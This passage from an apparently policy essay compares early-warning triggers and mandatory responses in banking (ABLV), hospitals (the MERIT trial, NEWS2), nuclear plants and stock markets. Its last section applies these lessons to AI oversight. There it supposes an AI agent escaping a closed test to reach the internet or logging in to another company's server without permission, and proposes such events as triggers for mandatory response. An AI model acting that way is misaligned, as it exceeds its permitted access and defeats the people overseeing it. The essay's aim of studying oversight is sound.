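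The European Central Bank was predicting what would happen to the subsidiary, while the ratios described its current position, so both could be right. The same Luxembourg court ordered the winding-up on July 2, 2019, more than 16 months after the European declaration (CSSF, *Dissolution and judicial liquidation*, 2019).

The authorities took 16 months to decide whether to close the subsidiary permanently, but the delay did less harm than it might have because the bank couldn't carry on as usual in the meantime. Luxembourg had quickly suspended its payments, on February 19, and the court confirmed the suspension when it refused the winding-up. The court also appointed administrators, who had to approve anything beyond protective measures, according to the CSSF's *ABLV Bank Luxembourg S.A* (2018).

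The General Court confirmed that the European decisions didn't automatically require a winding-up. EU officials had treated a finding of "failing or likely to fail" as final, but in Luxembourg it only led to a separate decision under a different test. In December 2025 the EU's highest court rejected ABLV's own challenge, according to MLex's *ABLV loses ECJ appeal over Single Resolution Board's no-resolution decision* (2025). That ruling supported the Single Resolution Board's power to make its decision, but came almost eight years after the bank's collapse.

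### Emergency teams in Australian hospitals

Hospitals provide the strongest evidence, because researchers have tested a shared criterion in a randomized trial. Patients on ordinary wards often show warning signs for hours before their hearts stop. Since the 1990s, some hospitals have had medical emergency teams that any staff member can call when a patient meets fixed criteria, such as a pulse above 140 beats a minute.

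*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. Staff at the 12 hospitals spent four months learning the criteria for calling the team, which the hospitals also printed on posters and attached to identity badges. The investigators then counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care for six months.

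Hospitals with the new system made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 with the system and 5.86 without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Staff had called the emergency team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

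The most likely explanation for these results is that the trial was too small, according to a commentary by Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*. The investigators had planned to detect a 30 percent reduction in the events they measured, but these were rarer than expected and varied more between hospitals. They later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. The observed reduction was about 9 percent, so the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. Chrysochoou and Gunn also point out that nobody checked how well each hospital kept the system going after the training.

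*Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the plan for a later trial, attributes more of the problem to the criteria. Fewer than half of the patients who went urgently to intensive care had met them. If staff called the new team for 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria, the criteria led to a call for fewer than about 15 percent of urgent admissions. The plan also reports that staff in both groups of hospitals referred about 90 percent of patients who met the criteria to intensive care teams, so some staff who didn't call the new team may have found help another way.

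More preparation might lead to more calls. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that prepared for 12 months instead of four and then made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, more than five times the MERIT rate. Its surgical patients were also less likely to die in the long term. But this was one hospital, and patients recovering from major surgery probably need emergency help more often than the average patient.

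### Early warning scores

Many hospitals now combine several vital signs into one score. England's standard version, NEWS2, gives points for abnormal breathing, pulse, temperature and other readings. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review and 7 an emergency response, so a nurse and a doctor in different hospitals can agree on how worrying a patient's readings are.

NEWS2 produces many false alarms, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are about to deteriorate, and a score flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else. It will flag 16 patients correctly and 98 wrongly, so only about one alarm in seven is real. Staff who see this every day may stop hurrying to respond.

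There is still little good evidence that scores improve patients' health. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) cites a review that found only one trial in which researchers randomly assigned individual patients. That trial showed no significant effect on transfers to intensive care.

The 2024 study itself was more encouraging. One American hospital automatically alerted a patient's nurse and doctor when a computer-generated score crossed a threshold, and gave them a set procedure for discussing the patient. The study compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should have been about equally ill. The alert was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the share who needed an emergency team, intensive care or resuscitation. The estimate was imprecise, and the design can't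 separate the effects of the score and the procedure.

A trial in South Korea may help to separate the effect of a warning score from the effect of a mandatory response. It introduced an AI warning score at four hospitals without requiring staff to change how they worked, and finished recruiting patients in March 2026. The researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. If the score alone helps patients, a mandatory response may matter less than the other comparisons suggest.

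### Emergency action levels at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants classify emergencies on a four-step scale, from an "unusual event" through an "alert" and a "site area emergency" to a "general emergency". Each step has emergency action levels, which are specific signs such as a radiation reading or the loss of a cooling system. The operator agrees on the initial levels with state and local governments, and the federal regulator approves them.

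The operator has to act first. Once its instruments show that the plant has reached a level, it has 15 minutes to declare the emergency and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. In a general emergency it also recommends measures such as evacuation, but public officials decide whether to order them.

Regulators introduced this scheme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the operator took almost three hours to declare an emergency. Its time limits are much shorter, but every plant has to follow them, so researchers have no similar plants without the scheme for comparison. The action levels mostly govern warnings. Separate automatic systems shut down the reactor, often before anyone declares an emergency.

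### Which ingredients accompanied faster action

The table shows which ingredients each case had and how quickly the responsible parties acted.

| Case | Common measure | Mandatory response | Named first actor | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks, May 2010 | Only for the market-wide halt | Yes, but the crash didn't meet the market-wide threshold | No, for individual stocks | Some venues paused while others kept trading |
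| US market-wide halts, March 2020 | S&P 500 index | Yes, at all exchanges | Not needed, because all stopped together | Simultaneous halts |
| US bank capital rules | Capital ratios | Yes | The bank's regulator | Reliable but often too late |
| US bank watch lists | Varied by regulator | No | The bank's regulator | Early warning, often followed by late action |
| ABLV Luxembourg | No | No, for the winding-up | Luxembourg's regulator, which needed a court's approval | Payments stopped within days; winding-up took 16 months |
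| MERIT hospitals | Fixed vital signs | Staff were taught to call, with little follow-up | No, any member of staff could call | More calls, but many missed |
| US nuclear plants | Emergency action levels | Yes, for declarations and warnings | The plant's operator | 15-minute limits, with no comparison group |

A mandatory response is the feature most clearly linked to speed. In March 2020, the exchanges had to halt trading once the index had fallen by 7 percent. Bank regulators, by contrast, often had good information from their watch lists more than a year before a failure, but still acted late when nothing obliged them to act. A shared measure seems to help when it comes with a duty to act.

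How early a measure shows trouble matters as much as the duty to act on it. Prompt corrective action required regulators to respond when a bank's capital was low, so it couldn't make them act while capital still looked healthy.

The evidence on naming who should act first is weaker. The volunteer's dilemma suggests that hospital staff will call for help less often when each can leave it to a colleague, but the MERIT trial didn't test this by assigning the call to one person. Bank regulators knew which banks they were responsible for and still acted slowly, so naming someone isn't enough without a duty to act. None of these cases changed only who should act first.

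Faster or more frequent intervention also did not always bring a benefit. MERIT hospitals called for help almost three times as often without a clear improvement in patients' health, and China's exchanges halted trading very quickly under a rule that regulators dropped within days.

### Where AI lacks a settled measure

A stock price has advantages over a test of an AI model's abilities. Thousands of people produce it by trading, no single company decides when to measure it, and everybody sees the result at once. It is also more precise. An exchange can measure an index's fall to within a fraction of a percent, while ten simulated attacks gave only a very rough estimate of GPT-5.5's true success rate.

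Capital ratios are a closer comparison, because they depend on a bank's own records and on judgments about which loans have gone bad. A bank can be slow to admit its losses, much as a developer can be slow to discover what its model can do. But banks follow common accounting rules, outside examiners inspect their books, and regulators can compare the ratios with hundreds of past failures. There is no similar record of AI disasters to show what test scores or levels of residual risk come before them.

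AI has some measures that are easy to agree on. The size of a training run is one, but certain events indicate danger better, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test or logging in to another company's server without permission. Two engineers with the same access records would usually agree on whether such an event had happened, so it could trigger a mandatory response, much as a 7 percent fall in the market triggers a trading halt.

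Such events wouldn't cover every danger. A model could give someone good advice on making a biological weapon without leaving its server or breaking into anything, and the records might show only an ordinary conversation. Developers and regulators would still have to assess that kind of risk by testing what the model knows and how well its safeguards work, which are the measures they have the most trouble agreeing on.
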